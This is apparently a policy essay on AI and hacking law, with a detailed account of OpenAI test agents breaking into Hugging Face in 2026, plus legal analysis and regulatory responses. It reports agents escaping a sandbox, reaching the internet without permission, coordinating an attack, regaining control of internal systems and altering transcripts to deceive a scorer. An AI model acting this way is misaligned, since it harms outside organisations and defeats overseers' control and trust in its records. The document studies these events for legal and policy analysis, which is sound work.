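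American hacking law works the same way. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* reports that Sohaib Akhter was convicted of conspiracy to commit computer fraud in a case about deleted government databases. The accused men had turned to an AI tool, according to *In comedy of errors, men accused of wiping gov databases*. The penalties can be heavy even without AI. Krebs (2026), in *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions*, reports a sentence of nearly six years for a soldier who stole the call records of more than 100 million AT&T customers in 2024. His hacks don't appear to have involved AI, but while in custody he used other inmates' email accounts to ask chatbots for working attack code, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *U.S. Army Soldier Sentenced to Nearly 6 Years for Hacking AT&T, Verizon*.

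So existing law covers hacking with AI, as Andreessen claimed, but some hackers are never identified. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that an unknown person used Claude for about a month to attack Mexican government agencies and steal tax and voter records. When Tech Brew (2026) covered the theft in February, nobody had attributed it to any person, group or country.

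President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It lists existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. Much of the rest of the order aims to make systems more resilient, through measures such as better defences for government networks, help for rural hospitals and community banks, and a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

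### Project Glasswing and the limits on Astra

By then the companies had begun to keep some models from the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, under a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were to find and repair flaws before hackers had a comparable model.

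The announcement also advertised the model's power, so some scepticism about Anthropic's motive was reasonable. But the company gave up general sales of its best model and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*).

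Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) added about 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare to the project. The existing partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model.

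OpenAI made a similar choice in September. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model at this level as one that, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but limit its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI declined to name them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a crucial source of revenue, so the restriction also fits its business interests.

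Refusals alone would not have been enough. In tests reported by The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests from people trying to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once with probability

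1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can ban an account before its tenth attempt. But the calculation shows why a company might withhold a function even from a model that usually refuses to misuse it.

### How much time a restricted release buys

Hackers don't need access to Mythos or Astra if they can download a model as good. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long it takes for such a model to become available by comparing two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

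AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on longer simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse on the long attack. During most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

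Applied to the two restricted models, these gaps give rough dates by which attackers might have an open equivalent.

| Restricted model | Gap assumed | Open equivalent by |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 6 to 10 months, as in 2025 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Astra (September 2026) | 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 |

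AISI warned that its results don't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. The earliest date was probably too pessimistic. The Decoder reports that in a later British and American test, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

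A particular organisation gets less time than the table suggests. If open models take *L* months to catch up, and the organisation gains access *j* months after the first partners and needs *f* months to repair what it finds, its margin is

L − j − f

The organisations that joined Glasswing in June had already lost nearly two months. With a gap of four to seven months, they had roughly two to five months left to find flaws, repair them and install the repairs. A large software company might manage that, but a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff could easily need longer, and it must first wait for its suppliers to produce the repairs.

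Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay had already called Glasswing "important but insufficient". A few months help if defenders use them, but the restriction doesn't protect against flaws that nobody repairs.

The lead also matters because no company can intervene when someone misuses an open model. Anthropic stopped GTG-1002 by banning its accounts, but there would have been no accounts to ban if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers. In AISI's tests, the two open models rarely refused requests. They were also cheap to use, with one long simulated attack costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

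### Why the burden fell on developers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose these restrictions themselves, though they were already dealing with officials. Trump's order of 2 June asked agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

Ten days later the government went much further, issuing an export control directive that required Anthropic to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government's letter cited national security without giving details, and Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass method. The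 law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

The directive fits Narayanan and Kapoor's three marks of an extraordinary intervention fairly well. It was precautionary, as far as the public could tell. It applied to a developer and its customers rather than to hackers. Congress wrote the export control laws, but officials applied them here through a letter that took effect immediately and gave no specific reasons. Yet the apparent danger was misuse, the risk that ordinary law supposedly handles best.

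Misuse leads to controls on developers because a government that can't catch offenders looks for someone they depend on whom it can reach. Banks have to check their customers for money laundering, and DNA suppliers ask who wants a dangerous sequence. Similarly, Anthropic has required security professionals since October 2026 to apply for one of three tiers of access to its advanced hacking functions.

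Such checks can become routine, like customer checks at a bank, but an overnight shutdown of a product used by people who have done nothing wrong is not ordinary regulation. Someone who expects all serious harm from AI to come from people could support either measure, depending on how many attackers the police can reach and how quickly open models catch up. The misuse view therefore does not determine how heavily a government will regulate the companies.

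The same restriction can also protect against both dangers. According to Axios, OpenAI designed Astra's additional safeguards to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

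## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, about 700 of its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Japanese teenagers whom police arrested for hacking with ChatGPT had chosen their own victims, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face. The attack is a good test of what existing law can do when there is no human hacker to arrest, because the public record of it is unusually detailed.

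### Two months of warnings

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives the results of a six-day investigation at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety.

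The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards.

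Similar trouble had begun in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for each other on an internal system.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One internal team noticed |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
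| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system | They took the system offline, but the leaders in charge didn't know about the messages |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody responded |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody responded |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
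| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network led staff to the agents | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI admitted publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, through its AI-assisted monitoring. Its staff shut the agents out, counted more than 17,000 recorded actions and reported the case to the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company couldn't tell whose model was behind it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its own security team had discovered the activity. That was true of the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

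The harm was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many agents had been stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible, because the flaw they were told to use couldn't produce the flag. They soon worked out how to generate the flag without solving the task. But they had read the test's published description and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer.

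OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents already had everything they needed to pass, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was

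(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a task some model had solved. This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, since agents on hard tasks also run for longer and have more time to find the board. But a test that let agents give up might have prevented much of the trouble.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. They divided up the work, with one agent handing out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

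In their written reasoning, the agents seemed to recognise a boundary. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Another wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, until a third agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A model's written reasoning is only partial evidence of what drives its behaviour, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. They were looking for information the company had, and they went ahead despite their doubts about taking it.

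Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. They reported that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

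### Human carelessness or rogue AI

Some commentators blamed OpenAI's staff. A law firm's note on Mondaq (2026) quotes the verdict that this was "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. Two days earlier, staff had found that agents had taken over one of the company's own systems, and within a day of the restart agents were on the internet again. OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring it uses in its commercial products, which it hadn't applied to the test, would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

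The other reading is that the models themselves were the problem. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and described the attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed". It had found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training then rewarded this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the incident, and on 19 July agents running on a third model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an OpenAI system. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

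"No human directed" is accurate, but it is also the description that helps OpenAI most in court. Carelessness explains why the agents got out and went unnoticed for so long, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. An ordinary program that leaks out of a badly run laboratory doesn't recruit other programs and plan a break-in. Platformer argued that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and the evidence supports both parts of that claim. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself reached a similar conclusion, that alignment had failed as much as security.

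Wijk and colleagues' findings slightly weaken the comfort that Kapoor and Narayanan took from how badly the agents hid their tracks. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they extensively researched how to alter them and developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive a scorer rather than their human overseers, but a person reading an altered transcript would have been misled too.

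The break-in was a loss of control in the everyday sense, but only narrowly. The agents acted against OpenAI's intent, and for eleven days after they got online nobody was in a position to stop them. Once staff understood what was happening, they ended the test within about a day. By 23 July they believed they had shut down every use of that family of research models, but on 29 July they found another copy still running. The incident fell far short of the stricter definition in Bengio's safety report.

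### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

Other developers had similar problems, which suggests that poor management at OpenAI was not the whole explanation. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, at least two of which had not noticed. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports that Meta disclosed a similar break-in at another company during testing, and that Google later made a comparable announcement.

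These cases have more ordinary causes than the attack on Hugging Face. Both Anthropic and Meta blamed a "misconfiguration". Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access when they did, so a model could have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents had to work to get online, and some noted that they were attacking an outsider. What OpenAI's agents did is therefore stronger evidence of misalignment than Anthropic's incidents, which point more to human error.

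In September, OpenAI acknowledged more cases, in which its models had got into Australian government systems without permission. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) links to Bot Mutiny's account of one such case, in which an agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. Australia found out from an email. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of agents misbehaving, though that figure probably includes many trivial events and false alarms. Even so, the problem appeared at four companies, so it can't be blamed on a brief lapse at one of them.

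### Why the federal hacking law probably doesn't apply

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports of the break-in, they would read like a criminal indictment. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him alongside lawyers who doubt that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers the case. Ohm's substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds a person who meant to break in, which the real case lacked.

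Prosecutors might try to get around this with section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers damage caused recklessly. But according to Mondaq, the damage must still result from intentionally accessing a protected computer without permission.

| What prosecutors must prove | State of mind | Evidence about OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Access to someone else's computer | Intentional | Nobody told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems |
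| Lack of permission | Awareness of the facts that made the access unauthorised | Some agents noted the problem, but there is no sign that staff knew at the time |
| Damage | Reckless | Staff had switched off safeguards and had seen agents get out before |

The evidence is strongest on damage, where the law requires the least. The law firm argues in its note that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off could still amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. This fairly describes what OpenAI did, but it doesn't establish intentional access.

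Two older cases that the note cites don't fill the gap either, because both defendants released their software on purpose, while OpenAI was trying, however badly, to contain its agents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintended effects on a car.

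Some lawyers expect the argument about intent to get stronger if such break-ins recur. Elimu Kajunju of the firm Rimon Law told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could claim not to have known what its agents might do. Agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, which weakens OpenAI's claim to have been surprised in July, though it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time. Knowing that agents sometimes break into other companies is also different from intending a particular break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't expect charges under the act as it stands.

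### Negligence and strict liability

Some civil claims don't require intent. A negligence claim depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and American judges sometimes decide that with the earlier formula for precautions, *q × L > c*. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, *c*, is less than the chance of an accident, *q*, times the loss it would cause, *L*. By 7 July OpenAI had good reason to think *q* was high, because its agents had already got out more than once. Applying its commercial monitoring to the test, or delaying the test until somebody had pieced together the earlier warnings, would probably have cost little. Hugging Face afterwards demanded computing power worth $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. That figure is not a measured loss, but if a break-in would cost that much, even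 a 1% chance of one would have justified spending up to $1 million to prevent it.

A court would still have to decide what reasonable care means for a developer of AI agents. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told Khaleej Times (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, 2026) that the law is "all a bit unwritten". Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubted that a criminal case would succeed but thought later plaintiffs would find it easier to prove that such accidents are foreseeable now that one has happened. An older obstacle is that many American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, when nobody is hurt and no property is physically damaged. Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly staff time and the cost of rebuilding its systems.

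Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its agents did, no matter how careful it had been. In the Los Angeles Times, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. His comparison supports a tougher rule than the one he drew from it. Under the traditional common law, the owner of an escaped tiger is liable even if the cage was locked, because keeping a tiger is dangerous no matter how careful the owner is.

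The two rules also give developers different reasons to be careful. Under negligence, a company that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, a company that runs *n* tests should expect to pay about

n × q × L

so it has a reason to run fewer dangerous tests as well as safer ones. But OpenAI was running this test to find out how dangerous its model was, and a rule that made such tests expensive could leave everyone knowing less about the models.

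Strict liability could also discourage developers from looking for their own accidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching old records, and most of the victims didn't know about them. If victims notice only a third of break-ins, a developer that never looks avoids two thirds of the claims. This is a strong reason to pair strict liability with a duty to investigate and report, but a weaker reason to reject strict liability, because negligence claims give a negligent company much the same incentive not to look.

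### The lawsuit in San Francisco

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for the time being. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. It is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly getting into other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents, and from using unfair business practices that threaten the public with serious harm.

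LASST's case combines three California laws. The state's hacking statute, Penal Code section 502, covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone else to access it. The Unfair Competition Law lets people injured by an unlawful business practice ask a court to stop it. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

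The wording on causing access fits better than the federal law because it can cover a company that set an agent running. But the company must still have acted knowingly. LASST argues that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind, meaning they suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. There is little public evidence for this. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July didn't know about the message board because another team's observations hadn't reached them, which looks more like poor communication than deliberate ignorance. Internal OpenAI documents could change that assessment.

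Section 1714.46 helps LASST less than it might seem to. It stops a defendant from blaming an agent's independent decisions for the result, but it doesn't treat the agent's knowledge as the company's, so a plaintiff who has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly must still do so. The section would be more useful in a negligence case, where a plaintiff only has to show carelessness and a defendant might otherwise try to use that excuse.

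LASST also has to show that it was injured itself. It says that its staff spent dozens of hours explaining the break-in to regulators, campaigners and the public instead of doing other work. A 2023 ruling gives this argument some support. The California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna under the same law after its staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies. OpenAI's lawyers will no doubt reply that LASST chose to do this work and that the group exists to explain such incidents.

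A court victory might change little. OpenAI denies ever knowingly breaking into anything, so an order not to do so knowingly would mostly repeat the law, although violating it would carry separate penalties. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. At the start of October, no court had yet ruled on the case, which OpenAI called "completely without merit".

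### Did SB 53 require a report?

The agents injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so California's SB 53 could have required a report only under its rule on models that deceive their developers. The duty to report under that rule is arguable at best. A regulator could argue that the agents used deception against OpenAI's controls by falsifying their transcripts, and that the rule's exception for tests designed to provoke deception doesn't cover a test of hacking skill. OpenAI could answer that the scorer was a marking tool rather than a safety control, and that such small alterations didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

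The gap made little difference in July, because OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to the attack. It mattered more in May and June, when agents got onto the internet and took over an internal system without hurting anyone. SB 53 probably didn't require a report of either event. Under a rule that covered near misses, state officials might have learned about the problem before the attack on Hugging Face.

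### What officials did, and what OpenAI did itself

Federal law enforcement has shown little interest in the developers. The FBI had announced no investigation by the time the Los Angeles Times surveyed the legal position. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard treats AI risk purely as human misuse, and it excludes every company whose agents broke into somebody's systems that summer. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, went slightly further and promised to investigate anyone "associated with AI" who breaks criminal law. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought that the Justice Department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that it would have to decide whether to make an example of one.

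Other officials moved faster. Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional investigation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, a broader subject than escaped agents. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the break-in, according to headlines collected in August in PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026). Florida's attorney general asked a court on 28 September to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a lawsuit the state had filed in June, before the break-in.

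The FTC is the most promising of these for supporters of ordinary regulation. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed thought it could treat an agent's hacking as an unfair or deceptive trade practice by the company. That approach wouldn't require proof that anyone intended the attack, so it would avoid the main weakness of the hacking laws.

None of these officials had stopped any training by the start of October. OpenAI itself halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. It also delayed training its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted the largest of those runs on 28 August, two days after publishing its technical report. *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, an ABC News story republished by The Pulse of NH, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, slowed the company's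 development further in September and that OpenAI then held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns.

These decisions were expensive for a company in a race, and they are evidence against the claim that competition always overrides caution. But OpenAI made them after the accident, and it alone decided when it was safe to start again. It may also have been responding to the lawsuits, inquiries and bad publicity, in which case ordinary politics deserves part of the credit.

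### Whether tort law can fill the gap

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it. The Los Angeles Times compared the coming argument over liability to the one over Section 230, the 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. But Bailey pointed out that hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology, and he wasn't sure that amending them for AI agents would help.

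The case for leaving the problem to tort law, the part of civil law that deals with accidents, is that it has adapted to new machines before without a special statute. Judges and juries already decide whether a product was designed carefully enough without needing a theory of machine intentions, and each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. If Congress wanted to do more, it could settle a narrow point, such as whether an agent's acts should legally count as those of the company running it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, noted in an opinion piece that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done what its agents did. A short law could apply the same rule to agents.

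However, tort law can only help if the victim discovers the break-in and is willing to sue. Hugging Face has reasons not to sue. OpenAI has helped with its investigation and given it special access to cybersecurity models, and Whitmer mentioned "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction but didn't explain them. Delangue demanded the agents' full records as well as the computing power, but nothing obliged OpenAI to provide either, and according to The Next Web, it had not publicly committed to doing so.

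A court also needs to know who at OpenAI knew what in May and June, the part of the story outsiders have examined least. OpenAI kept the earlier training incidents and its handling of the affair outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' inquiry. METR now wants independent investigators to examine such incidents routinely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access they would need: the models, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and searches of the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

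A lawsuit could produce some of this. If LASST's case gets past the early motions, its lawyers can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath. But they would be looking for proof of what the company knew, not why its models behaved as they did. Answering that second question takes specialists who can run the models again. Wijk and colleagues had that kind of access only because OpenAI invited them, and they acknowledged that, while writing, they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from doing the same.

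## The White House accord and the bills in Congress

OpenAI voluntarily admitted outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, but no federal law requires AI companies to do so. In September 2026, six technology companies promised the White House they would hire outside reviewers. Several bills would require such reviews, and some would let officials shut down a model, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

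### The March framework

On 20 March, the Trump administration set out what it wanted from Congress in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers the sexual exploitation of children, self-harm, deepfakes, scams aimed at older people, unauthorised copies of a person's voice or face, higher electricity bills and censorship. Most of the listed harms to individuals are misuse. Its only request about the most capable models is that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand them and make plans for any concerns, and it doesn't mention loss of control.

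The administration also sided with the misuse view on institutions. It told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body" for AI and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. States could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children, but they couldn't regulate how companies develop AI or penalise a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

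That last protection wouldn't have covered OpenAI in July, because no outsider was using its models. The limit on regulating development matters more for loss of control. It would stop states from setting rules for how companies train and test their models, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

### Six signatures and four layers of control

The White House position changed after the summer's incidents. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

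Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them too.
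4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that managers act on them.

The first layer covers both misuse and loss of control, so the White House had accepted within six months that companies need to guard against their own models. It left the method to the companies, which will meet regularly to agree on standards. The government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a test. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could carry on even if an auditor reported that it had no reliable way to contain its agents.

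The accord allows for its measures to become law later, and Zuckerberg called it a starting point. Two weeks earlier, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, had suggested that the industry work out its own rules first and that Congress then "codify some of them", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The precautions that biologists agreed on at Asilomar also became binding later, through NIH grants. The government can't use grants to bind AI companies that pay for their own research, so it would need a statute.

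### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in technology. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

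The Force is a task force of existing officials, not a new regulator. Its main job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do, so the report is due at the start of February 2027. The Force will also review how companies report AI-related breaches and how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

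Ferguson's two jobs could conflict. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, while the Force is supposed to help American companies stay in front.

### The case against mandatory rules, and the case for them

The administration's main argument is about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its lead. Clayton presented the lead as a matter of safety, saying "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would add to the dangers from America's adversaries, including ones nobody has identified yet (AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). This is a serious argument about misuse. If a hostile state had the best hacking models, strict rules for American companies wouldn't protect American hospitals, and slower American development might leave the hospitals' defenders with worse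 tools.

Leading in AI helps a country much less with loss of control, because the leader is also the first to run models that nobody has learned to contain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American laboratory.

Trump also argues that the government can already act. He wrote in September that it had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and he thinks federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. He has a point about regulatory power, since the Commerce Department's export controls in June led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the concern behind the controls arose from a method Amazon researchers had found for bypassing one model's safeguards, and that the department lifted the controls that same month. The claim about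 criminal power is weaker, because federal hacking law probably doesn't apply when a company's AI agents break into a system without anyone intending it.

Finally, Johnson thinks that warnings about AI wiping out humanity are overstated and that companies can slow down by themselves if they want to. Trump went further and called the issue a "hoax". OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra supports Johnson's view that companies can slow down by themselves, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do when a rival is about to overtake them.

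Critics doubt that companies can be trusted to judge their own products. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, as saying that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful and their reasons for acting become less clear. Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent testing under federal standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, points out that no law guarantees that a developer can shut down its own system.

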